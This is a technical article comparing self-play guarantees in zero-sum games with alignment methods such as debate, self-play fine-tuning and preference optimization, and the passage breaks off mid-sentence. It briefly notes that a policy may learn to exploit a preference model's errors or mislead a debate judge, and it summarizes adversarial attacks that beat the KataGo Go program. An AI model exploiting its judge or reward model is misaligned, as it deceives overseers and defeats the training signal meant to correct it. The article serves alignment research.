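# Self-play in AI alignment: which guarantees of zero-sum games carry over to debate, self-play fine-tuning, preference optimization and self-critique

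## What is self-play, and which alignment techniques use the word?

Self-play means training a program by having it play against itself or an earlier copy of itself. The idea comes from board games. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that learned, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. One version of the program kept adjusting how it scored positions while a second version stayed fixed. Whenever the adjusting version won, its settings replaced the other's. Samuel's sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much better program that was "still unable to outplay checker masters". Self-play came closer to master level in backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, had a neural network choose the moves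 for both sides, starting from random weights. After 200,000 games the network was a strong intermediate player. A later version, with hand-designed features and a shallow search added, lost a forty-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

DeepMind's results made self-play famous. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a Go program that started from random play and, after three days of games against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, a more general program, learned chess and shogi the same way. Given only the rules, it surpassed Stockfish, the leading chess engine, after four hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it then lost none of 100 match games against Stockfish.

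Self-play seems well suited to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because human demonstrations and judgments are expensive, and on hard questions people may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and training them by self-play because it "has shown impressive performance in games". The paper compares debate to Go. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but another copy of AlphaZero can show the countermove, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. The paper describes AlphaZero as "our debate model with human judge replaced with rules of Go".

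*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cited "the success of self-play mechanisms" in games as the inspiration for a method that needs no new human annotation. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) argued that debate "might be fairly competitive as a general training procedure" because it is reinforcement learning by self-play on a zero-sum game, and such training had worked for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But he noted that debate needs a human in the loop. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because scoring each one took almost no effort, and a person cannot judge debates at that rate. Hubinger considers replacing the person with a model that predicts their verdicts, but this brings safety problems of its own.

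### The vocabulary of games and of fine-tuning

A language model answers a prompt by drawing a response at random from a probability distribution, called its policy. If a prompt had only three possible responses, the policy might give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training would change these probabilities. In game theory terms, the policy is a strategy, and the payoff is the number a player tries to maximize.

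In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A game whose payoffs add to some other constant is equivalent. For example, if two policies win 60% and 40% of their comparisons, subtracting one half from each gives +0.1 and −0.1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by choosing each move a third of the time, because a player who plays rock more often gives the other a reason to play paper more often. If both players choose from the same set of responses and the payoff is a win rate, an equilibrium policy has an expected win rate of at least 50% against every other policy. Researchers who study preferences call such a policy a von Neumann winner.

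Most of these methods also need a measure of how far training has moved a policy. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose an old policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and a new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, about 0.082 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies gives 0.087, so the divergence is not symmetric, as a distance would be.

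The simplest way to adapt a pretrained model is to fine-tune it on demonstrations. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the model's probability of producing them. The loss for each response is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a response with probability 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 and one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the model's distribution of responses exactly matches that of the demonstrations.

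Training from preferences asks less of people. They compare two responses and say which is better, which is often easier than writing a good one. To turn comparisons into something a model can maximize, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a single score $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference in scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

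If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 88%. The assumption is strong because no set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, perhaps because judges attend to accuracy in one comparison and brevity in another. The model's best fit then gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

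Given scores, the standard approach trains the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on demonstrations:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference policy. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and have scores of 1 and 0, the probability of the better one rises to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and to 99.995% with $\beta = 0.1$.

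Doing this in two stages, first fitting the scores and then running reinforcement learning on them, is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. They solved the formula for the best policy backwards. The score of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate score model. Let $s(y)$ stand for the part of the score that survives, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with both probabilities taken at the response $y$. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$ the loss is

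$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and both responses start at probability 0.10, the loss begins at ln 2, or 0.693. If training raises the winner to 0.20 and lowers the loser to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.626. It falls to the same value if the winner drops to 0.08 and the loser to 0.02, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two proportional changes. Each training step gives the most weight to pairs that the current policy still ranks in the wrong order.

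DPO trains a policy on a fixed dataset of comparisons, with no opponent, so it is not self-play. It starts to look like self-play when it is repeated in rounds and each new policy generates the responses for the next round.

### Four techniques

In debate, two copies of a model see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and training pushes each copy to raise its probability of winning. The judge is a person or, to save human time, a model trained to predict the person's verdicts. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

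Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from Chen and colleagues, starts with a model already trained on a set of human demonstrations. The model writes its own response to each prompt in the set. A new copy of the model then learns to prefer the human response to the old copy's, using a loss much like DPO's. The new copy then writes the responses for the next round, and the cycle repeats. SPIN needs no judge because it always treats the human response as the better one.

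Iterative preference optimization uses a judge instead of demonstrations. The model writes several responses to each prompt, the judge compares them, and training shifts the policy towards the preferred ones. The updated policy then writes the next batch. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a constant-sum game in which the policy plays against itself from the previous round, and uses a small fixed preference model called PairRM as the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model in training is the judge, and it grades its own responses on a five-point scale before a round of DPO.

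Self-critique has the loosest connection to games. A model drafts a response, criticizes the draft and revises it. In the basic form its weights stay frozen, so only the response improves. Other versions update the weights. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) applies the term "self-play" to a method in which a critic and a generator of reasoning steps train against each other. Irving and colleagues treat a system that both answers questions and points out flaws in answers as the stage just before debate.

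The table sets the four beside Go.

| Technique | The two players | Does the opponent learn? | Payoff | Who awards it | Does the judge stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, as in AlphaZero | Two copies of one network | Yes, both sides use the latest weights | Win or loss | The rules of the game | Yes |
| Debate | Two copies of one model | Yes | Probability of winning the debate | A person, or a model that predicts the person's verdict | Not entirely: people vary, and developers may retrain the predictor |
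| Self-play fine-tuning | The new model and its previous iteration | Only between iterations | How well the new model separates human responses from the old model's | No one; the human response wins by definition | Yes: the demonstrations do not change |
| Iterative preference optimization | The policy and its previous round | Only between rounds | Probability that the judge prefers the response | A preference model, or the model itself | Yes with PairRM; no with self-rewarding |
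| Self-critique | The model as writer and as critic | Not in the basic form | Often none; otherwise a verdict on the critique or the revision | The model itself, or an outside check | Yes while the weights are frozen; otherwise it depends on the version |

The entries under "who awards it" matter most for the comparison with games. The rules of Go fix how every game is scored, and no style of play can change that. A human judge can be misled, a preference model has errors that a policy may learn to exploit, and a model that grades itself carries its own errors into its training data. Self-play fine-tuning avoids these problems because it has no verdict, which raises the question of what its players are competing over.

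The word has spread to recent systems, which often pair a proposer, which invents problems, with a solver, which attempts them. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes self-play as one model taking several roles, with game rules deciding the outcomes. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, define it as training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents. After surveying 1,250 papers, they complain that labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" conflate "fundamentally different ambitions". They have a point, since many proposer-solver systems are not zero-sum games. In one method that *SPADE* (2026) describes, the proposer is rewarded for problems that the solver solves sometimes but not always. It earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, so the two payoffs cannot add to a constant. Most of this newer work does still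 resemble games in having outcomes that a program can check. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found it concentrated in fields such as mathematics and programming, where such checks exist, whereas alignment mostly concerns questions whose answers no program can check.

### Three promises

Someone who calls an alignment technique self-play may be promising any of three things, and a technique can keep one without keeping the others.

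One guarantee is convergence to an equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Wu and colleagues claim that their algorithm converges to one, at least approximately. Irving and colleagues only hope for this in debate. They write that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, self-play might find approximate equilibria in which both debaters try to tell the truth. In both cases, the equilibrium depends on how the judge scores the game, so an equilibrium policy may still give wrong answers if the judge is careless.

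Another promise of self-play is improvement at every iteration. Silver and Hassabis describe AlphaGo Zero this way, with each round making the program slightly stronger and its practice games slightly better. This regularity came partly from requiring a newly trained version to win 55% of its games against the best earlier player before it could take over generating games. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating one network. A program can also beat its predecessor every time without making overall progress. If a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, its successor can win every game by always playing paper, the next by always playing scissors, and the one after that by always playing rock again.

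The most widely appealing promise of self-play is that human data does not limit how good a program can become. Tesauro noted that a program that learns from its own games does not inherit its teachers' mistakes, and Silver and Hassabis called AlphaGo Zero "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In both programs, the rules of the game took the place of human teachers. The alignment techniques have no such rules, so they still depend on human demonstrations in self-play fine-tuning, human verdicts in debate, or the human comparisons behind a preference model. Yuan and colleagues explicitly identify this bottleneck and try to remove it by letting the judge improve together with the policy, though they expect the effect to saturate in practice.

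## What does self-play guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game?

Self-play has been proven able to find an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proofs cover a simple setting in which two players simultaneously choose from a finite list of actions, and a fixed table gives the payoff for every pair of choices. Go fits this setting if an action is a complete plan covering every possible position. A language model fits it if an action is a whole response to a prompt, limited in length, although the list of possible responses would be too long to write out.

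### The minimax theorem and regret

Let $u(p,q)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses policy $p$ and the second uses policy $q$. The second player's payoff is $-u(p,q)$. Suppose the first player has to announce $p$ in advance. The second player will then pick the $q$ that hurts most, so the first player can secure $\max_p \min_q u(p,q)$ and no more. If the second player has to announce first, the first player gets $\min_q \max_p u(p,q)$. Going second looks like an advantage, and with single actions it is one, since anyone who announces "rock" loses to paper. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the advantage disappears once players can announce a mixture of actions:

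$$\max_p \min_q u(p,q) = \min_q \max_p u(p,q) = v$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. An equilibrium policy guarantees a player this value even if the opponent knows the policy exactly. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player who chooses each move with probability one third does no worse by announcing this policy. If both players choose from the same actions and the payoff is a win rate, the value is one half.

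Linear programming can compute such a policy when the table is small. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, list three problems with this approach: the player may not know the table, the table may be too large, and the opponent may be weak enough that another policy would do better than the cautious equilibrium policy. They instead have the player learn by playing the game repeatedly.

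The measure of success for such a learner is regret, the difference between what the best single policy would have earned, chosen with hindsight, and what the player actually earned. Suppose that over 100 games of rock-paper-scissors an opponent plays rock 60 times, paper 20 times and scissors 20 times. Always playing paper would have earned 60 − 20 = 40 points. A player who earned 10 has a regret of 30, or 0.3 per game. In general, over $T$ rounds in which the players use policies $p_t$ and $q_t$, the first player's average regret is

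$$\max_p \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p,q_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,q_t)$$

### From low regret to equilibrium

Low regret is a weak condition on each player separately, but if both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average policies must be close to equilibrium. The proof takes three steps.

Let the players' average regrets be $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be their average iterates, and let $\bar u$ be the first player's average payoff over the whole run. For any fixed policy, meeting $q_1, \dots, q_T$ once each earns the same on average as meeting the mixture $\bar q$ every time. The first player's regret therefore gives

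$$\max_p u(p,\bar q) - \bar u \le \varepsilon_1$$

The second player wants $u$ to be small, so the same reasoning for that player gives

$$\bar u - \min_q u(\bar p,q) \le \varepsilon_2$$

Adding the two lines removes $\bar u$:

$$\max_p u(p,\bar q) - \min_q u(\bar p,q) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

The left side is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. If each average regret is 0.02, the two possible gains add up to at most 0.04. As the average regrets go to zero, the gap goes to zero too.

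The inequality also proves the minimax theorem, because the duality gap is at least as large as the difference between the theorem's two sides. Freund and Schapire prove the theorem this way, except that their second player plays a best response in every round. They developed the method further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

The cancellation of $\bar u$ depends on the two payoffs adding to a constant. Otherwise, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed action. This property is weak, since *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a result that such a pattern can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

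In self-play, one policy plays both sides, so with win rates as payoffs it earns exactly one half in every round. If its average regret is $\varepsilon$, no opponent can therefore beat the average iterate more than $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ of the time.

### Multiplicative weights

A player still needs a way of keeping regret low against an opponent who may do anything. The classic method is multiplicative weights. After each round, the player multiplies the probability of every action $a$ by a factor that grows with the payoff $a$ would have earned, and rescales:

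$$p_{t+1}(a) = \frac{p_t(a)\,e^{\eta\,u(a,q_t)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_b p_t(b)\,e^{\eta\,u(b,q_t)}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how much one round changes the policy. The formula has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty in preference training, with the previous policy as the reference and $\beta = 1/\eta$. Wu and colleagues start from this update in their preference algorithm. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) shows that, with a constant step size, adding up the payoffs from all rounds so far and penalizing the KL divergence from the starting policy gives the same policies. Every past opponent therefore continues to influence the policy, unlike when a learner trains only to beat the latest opponent.

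The regret bound follows from tracking the KL divergence between a fixed comparison policy $p^*$ and the current policy. Taking logarithms of the update gives an exact identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_t) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_{t+1}) = \eta\,u(p^*,q_t) - \ln Z_t$$

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits the last term: $\ln Z_t \le \eta\,u(p_t,q_t) + \eta^2/8$. Substituting this in shows that whenever $p^*$ earns much more than the current policy, the current policy moves towards $p^*$. It can only do so for a limited time, since the divergence starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero. Summing over all $T$ rounds and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

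$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

Increasing the step size $\eta$ reduces the first term but increases the second. The bound is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8\,\mathrm{KL}/T}$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/(2T)}$. Koehler's *Lecture 15* (2026) proves the bound for a player who starts from the uniform policy, where the divergence is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For a general starting policy, the appendix of *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) gives a bound with the same first term and a second term of $\eta/2$ times the square of the largest absolute payoff. Subtracting one half from every payoff doesn't change the game, and it reduces the second term to $\eta/8$.

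For rock-paper-scissors scored by win rate, with a tie counting as half a win, a uniform start and 100 rounds give a bound of $\sqrt{1.10/200}$, or 0.074. No opponent could then have a win rate above about 57% against the average iterate. After 10,000 rounds, this limit falls to 50.7%.

A language model starts much further from the best response. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of one in a million under the starting policy. The KL term is then ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. After three rounds the bound is 1.5, which is useless for payoffs that never exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,760 rounds. If the starting probability is zero, the divergence is infinite and the bound never applies, because multiplicative updates leave the probability at zero. The bound is a worst case and a real run may do much better, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a run of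 three or four iterations.

### Why the last policy can get worse

These results concern the average iterate. To use it, developers would have to keep every policy from the run and draw one at random for each game, but they normally deploy the last one. The last policy can move away from equilibrium even while the average approaches it.

Take rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, and a starting policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against this policy, rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, paper earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors earns 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. With a step size of 1, multiplicative weights multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 1.284 and 0.779. After rescaling, the new policy is about (0.492, 0.316, 0.192). Rock's probability has moved slightly toward its equilibrium value of 1/3, but the policy as a whole is further from equilibrium.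 The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$, with the uniform equilibrium as $p^*$, has risen from about 0.057 to 0.072.

More updates make it worse. After five, the policy is about (0.13, 0.61, 0.26) and the divergence is 0.19. A best-responding opponent could earn 0.25 per game against the starting policy, 0.47 against this one, and only 0.15 against the average of all six policies.

The identity behind the regret bound also explains the drift. The uniform policy has an expected payoff of zero against any policy, so the divergence from it grows by $\ln Z_t$ at each update. This amount is never negative, because $Z_t$ is an average of $e^{\eta x}$ over payoffs $x$ that average zero, and $e^{\eta x}$ is at least $1 + \eta x$. A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. With a step of 0.1, the first increase in divergence is about a hundredth as large.

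Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, in the limit of infinitely small steps. They found that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, play circles without converging or spiralling outwards, and almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Average regret still falls in inverse proportion to the elapsed time, so a developer can't tell from low regret whether the current policy has settled down.

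With steps of ordinary size, the circles become outward spirals. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play moves away from an equilibrium of this kind and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. This holds even if the players shrink their steps over time or use different step sizes. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends the result to a randomized version of the method.

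Mertikopoulos and colleagues note, however, that their dynamics can converge when the game has a unique equilibrium in which each player uses a single action. For example, if a judge prefers one response to every alternative, the last policy can settle on it. The convergence problem arises in games whose equilibrium requires players to randomize among actions.

### Three ways to make the last policy converge

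One remedy is to penalize both players for departing from a reference policy. The penalty gives the game a single equilibrium, and suitable learning methods then converge to it without averaging. But this equilibrium differs from the original game's. Suppose the reference policy in rock-paper-scissors is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, the new equilibrium is about (0.46, 0.32, 0.22), and a best response still earns 0.24 per game against it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about (0.34, 0.35, 0.31), and a best response earns only 0.03. A weaker penalty keeps the equilibrium closer to the original but damps the cycling less.

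The proximal-point method removes this bias by solving the penalized game, making the solution the new reference policy, and repeating. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the first solution reduces the divergence from the true, uniform equilibrium from 0.057 to 0.044, whereas one step of multiplicative weights raised it to 0.072. The only difference is that the proximal method computes payoffs against the new policy, which it is solving for, instead of the old one. Each proximal step therefore reduces the divergence by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p_{t+1}\|p_t)$, so the divergence never increases.

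The new policy appears on both sides of its own equation, however, so finding it takes an inner loop of training. An approximation that needs less computation takes a trial step to predict the opponent's next policy, then goes back and takes the real step using payoffs against the trial policy. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) uses a large trial step and a small real one, and proves that the last iterate converges when the equilibrium is unique and the real step is small enough.

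Optimistic updates avoid the trial step by extrapolating. The player assumes that payoffs will change by as much in the next round as they did in the last, so it replaces $u_t$ in the update with $2u_t - u_{t-1}$. If paper earned 0.25 last round and 0.30 this round, the player updates as if it had earned 0.35. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that multiplicative weights with this correction converges in the last iterate, again for games with a unique equilibrium.

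All these methods assume that a player learns what every action would have earned. A model in training learns only about the responses it produced, which is closer to bandit feedback, and convergence is then much slower. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a method whose last-iterate error shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, where earlier methods achieved $T^{-1/8}$ with high probability or $T^{-1/6}$ on average. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds at $T^{-1/8}$, 10,000 at the new rate, and 100 at the $T^{-1/2}$ rate of the averaging argument. *The Harder Path* (2026) explains that averaging is the easier target because an algorithm that only has to output a good policy at the end can play badly along the way.

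### When beating the previous version means getting stronger

Many self-play systems use a simpler method than any of these. They train a new version to beat the current one, replace the current one with it, and repeat. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out when this leads to real progress.

A game is called transitive if every player has a rating and the result of any match depends only on the difference between the two ratings. In such a game, a version that beats the previous one has a higher rating, so it does better against every opponent than its predecessor does. With an S-shaped curve to convert rating differences into win probabilities, this is the Elo system used in chess, which is mathematically the same as the Bradley-Terry model of preferences.

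In such games, self-play also has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent, because it keeps the opponent close to the learner's own level. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a player 5 points ahead wins 99.3% of the time, and a small gain in rating raises that win rate only about 1/38 as much as it would against an equal opponent. Training against a weak opponent therefore soon provides almost no signal.

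A game is cyclic if each player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. Relative to 50%, A's average margin over all three players, itself included, is +5 percentage points, B's is 0 and C's is −5. In the transitive part, each margin is the difference between two players' averages, so A beats B by 5 points, B beats C by 5 and A beats C by 10. Subtracting these from the actual margins leaves the cyclic part, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 15 points each. A training run could move from C to B to A and back to C, with each new version beating the previous one.

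The oldest response to this problem, fictitious play, trains the new version against the average of all earlier opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, if those opponents mostly played rock, the best response is paper. Once paper has become common enough, the best response becomes scissors, and over time the proportions even out to a third each. More elaborate methods keep a population of policies. At each stage they compute an equilibrium mixture of the members, train a new policy to beat that mixture, and add it to the population. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced a variant that encourages each member to specialize in the opponents it already beats.

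Balduzzi and colleagues tested these methods on two highly cyclic games in which players divide limited resources between several contests. Both population methods did far better than plain self-play, and the specializing variant did best. Training against all earlier policies with equal weight worked about as well as training against the equilibrium mixture. But a population can protect only against strategies it contains or has played against. They also note that a policy that looks inferior may be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

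### Superhuman Go programs are not at equilibrium

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether cycles matter in Go by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Cycles might matter little in Go, since ratings predict results well and some researchers have argued that games of this kind become more transitive as skill increases.

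Researchers froze the Go program KataGo and trained another program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. The first adversary, trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

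This adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already far beyond the best human players. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary and lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle that includes some of the strongest play there is. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

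KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own, and new adversaries beat all of them. For the first of their own defences, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

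| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
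| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the programs under attack searched different numbers of positions, and more search helps the defender. The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program from the nine-round experiment, the adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. But an equilibrium policy, playing both colours equally often, would win at least half its games against any opponent, including one trained to beat it. The program under attack falls short of that in every row of the table but one, even though most of these programs play better than any human. The exception is the May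 2023 version of KataGo, which won about 53% of its games, but its successors, which had more training of the same kind, lost most of their games to new adversaries.

Go has fixed rules and strictly opposed players, so the failure must lie in the learning. In terms of regret, KataGo's self-play had apparently never found the ring strategy, which would have won nearly every game against its networks playing without search. The strategy also worked on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, so averaging over the later versions would probably not have helped much. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration, but they do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. Their nine-round experiment suggests that new opponents alone are not enough, because the program learned to beat each adversary it met and then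 lost to another variation on the ring strategy that a human would find no harder to handle.

Both teams recommend trying methods designed to find equilibria, some of which have worked in other large games. Programs using counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps regret low at every decision point, have beaten professional poker players. A method based on penalties has scaled to Stratego, whose game tree is vastly larger than Go's. Neither team tried these methods on Go.

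### What the guarantees require

A claim that self-play will reach an equilibrium policy needs all of the following:

1. **Fixed payoffs.** The same pair of actions must have the same expected payoff in every round. If the scoring changes during training, the average policies come from several different games and need not be close to equilibrium in any of them.
2. **Strictly opposed interests.** The two payoffs must add to a constant. Otherwise the players' average earnings do not cancel in the proof, and low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium.
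3. **Low regret for both players.** Each player must do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, including policies that training has never tried. Beating the previous version is not enough.
4. **Enough iterations.** The number of rounds needed grows with the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best response, and with the inverse square of the error allowed.
5. **Averaging, or a method whose last iterate converges.** Developers must either deploy the mixture of all policies from the run or train with a method such as optimistic or proximal updates. A fixed penalty towards a reference policy also makes the last policy converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

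## Does self-play fine-tuning play a game or imitate its data?

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is a form of imitation that uses a two-player zero-sum game to produce its training signal. It learns from demonstrations instead of a judge, and the solution of the game is a model that reproduces those demonstrations.

### One iteration, step by step

Chen and colleagues start from a model that has already learned from the demonstrations by ordinary fine-tuning. Each iteration then has three steps:

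1. The current model, $p_t$, writes a response $y'$ to each prompt $x$. The dataset supplies its own response $y$.
2. A scoring function $f$, the "main player", learns to score $y$ above $y'$.
3. The model, now the "opponent player", changes its policy to earn higher scores from $f$, with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for departing from $p_t$.

The third step needs no training of its own. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each probability in $p_t$ by $e^{f/\lambda}$ and rescales. Chen and colleagues allow only scoring functions of the form $f = \lambda \log(p_\theta/p_t)$, where $p_\theta$ is itself a language model. Putting this into the formula gives $p_\theta$ back, so the model inside the trained scoring function is already the next opponent. The whole iteration comes down to minimizing one loss:

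$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_t(y'|x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

This is the DPO loss, with the dataset's response as the winner, the old model's response as the loser and the old model as the reference policy. Unlike ordinary DPO, SPIN replaces the losing responses and the reference policy at every iteration.

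### Where exact training would end

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about this loss. Theorem 5.2 covers any convex, decreasing $\ell$ with a negative slope at zero, and assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly. It has two halves:

- If $p_t$ equals the data distribution, then $p_t$ is a global minimum of the loss for every $\lambda \ge 0$.
- If $p_t$ differs from the data distribution, there is some $\lambda$ for which $p_t$ is not a global minimum.

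The proof of the first half uses symmetry. If $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, they can be swapped, so any value $z$ inside the loss is as likely as $-z$. Since $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss of an unchanged model.

The second half, which the paper calls "necessity", is weaker than that name suggests. The proof shows that matching the data distribution is better than leaving the model unchanged when $\lambda$ is small enough. It does not show this for whatever $\lambda$ a developer uses, or that repeated training ever reaches the data distribution.

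Theorem 5.4 is more informative. It assumes the logistic loss above, a model that can represent the result, and training that finds the global minimum. The next policy is then

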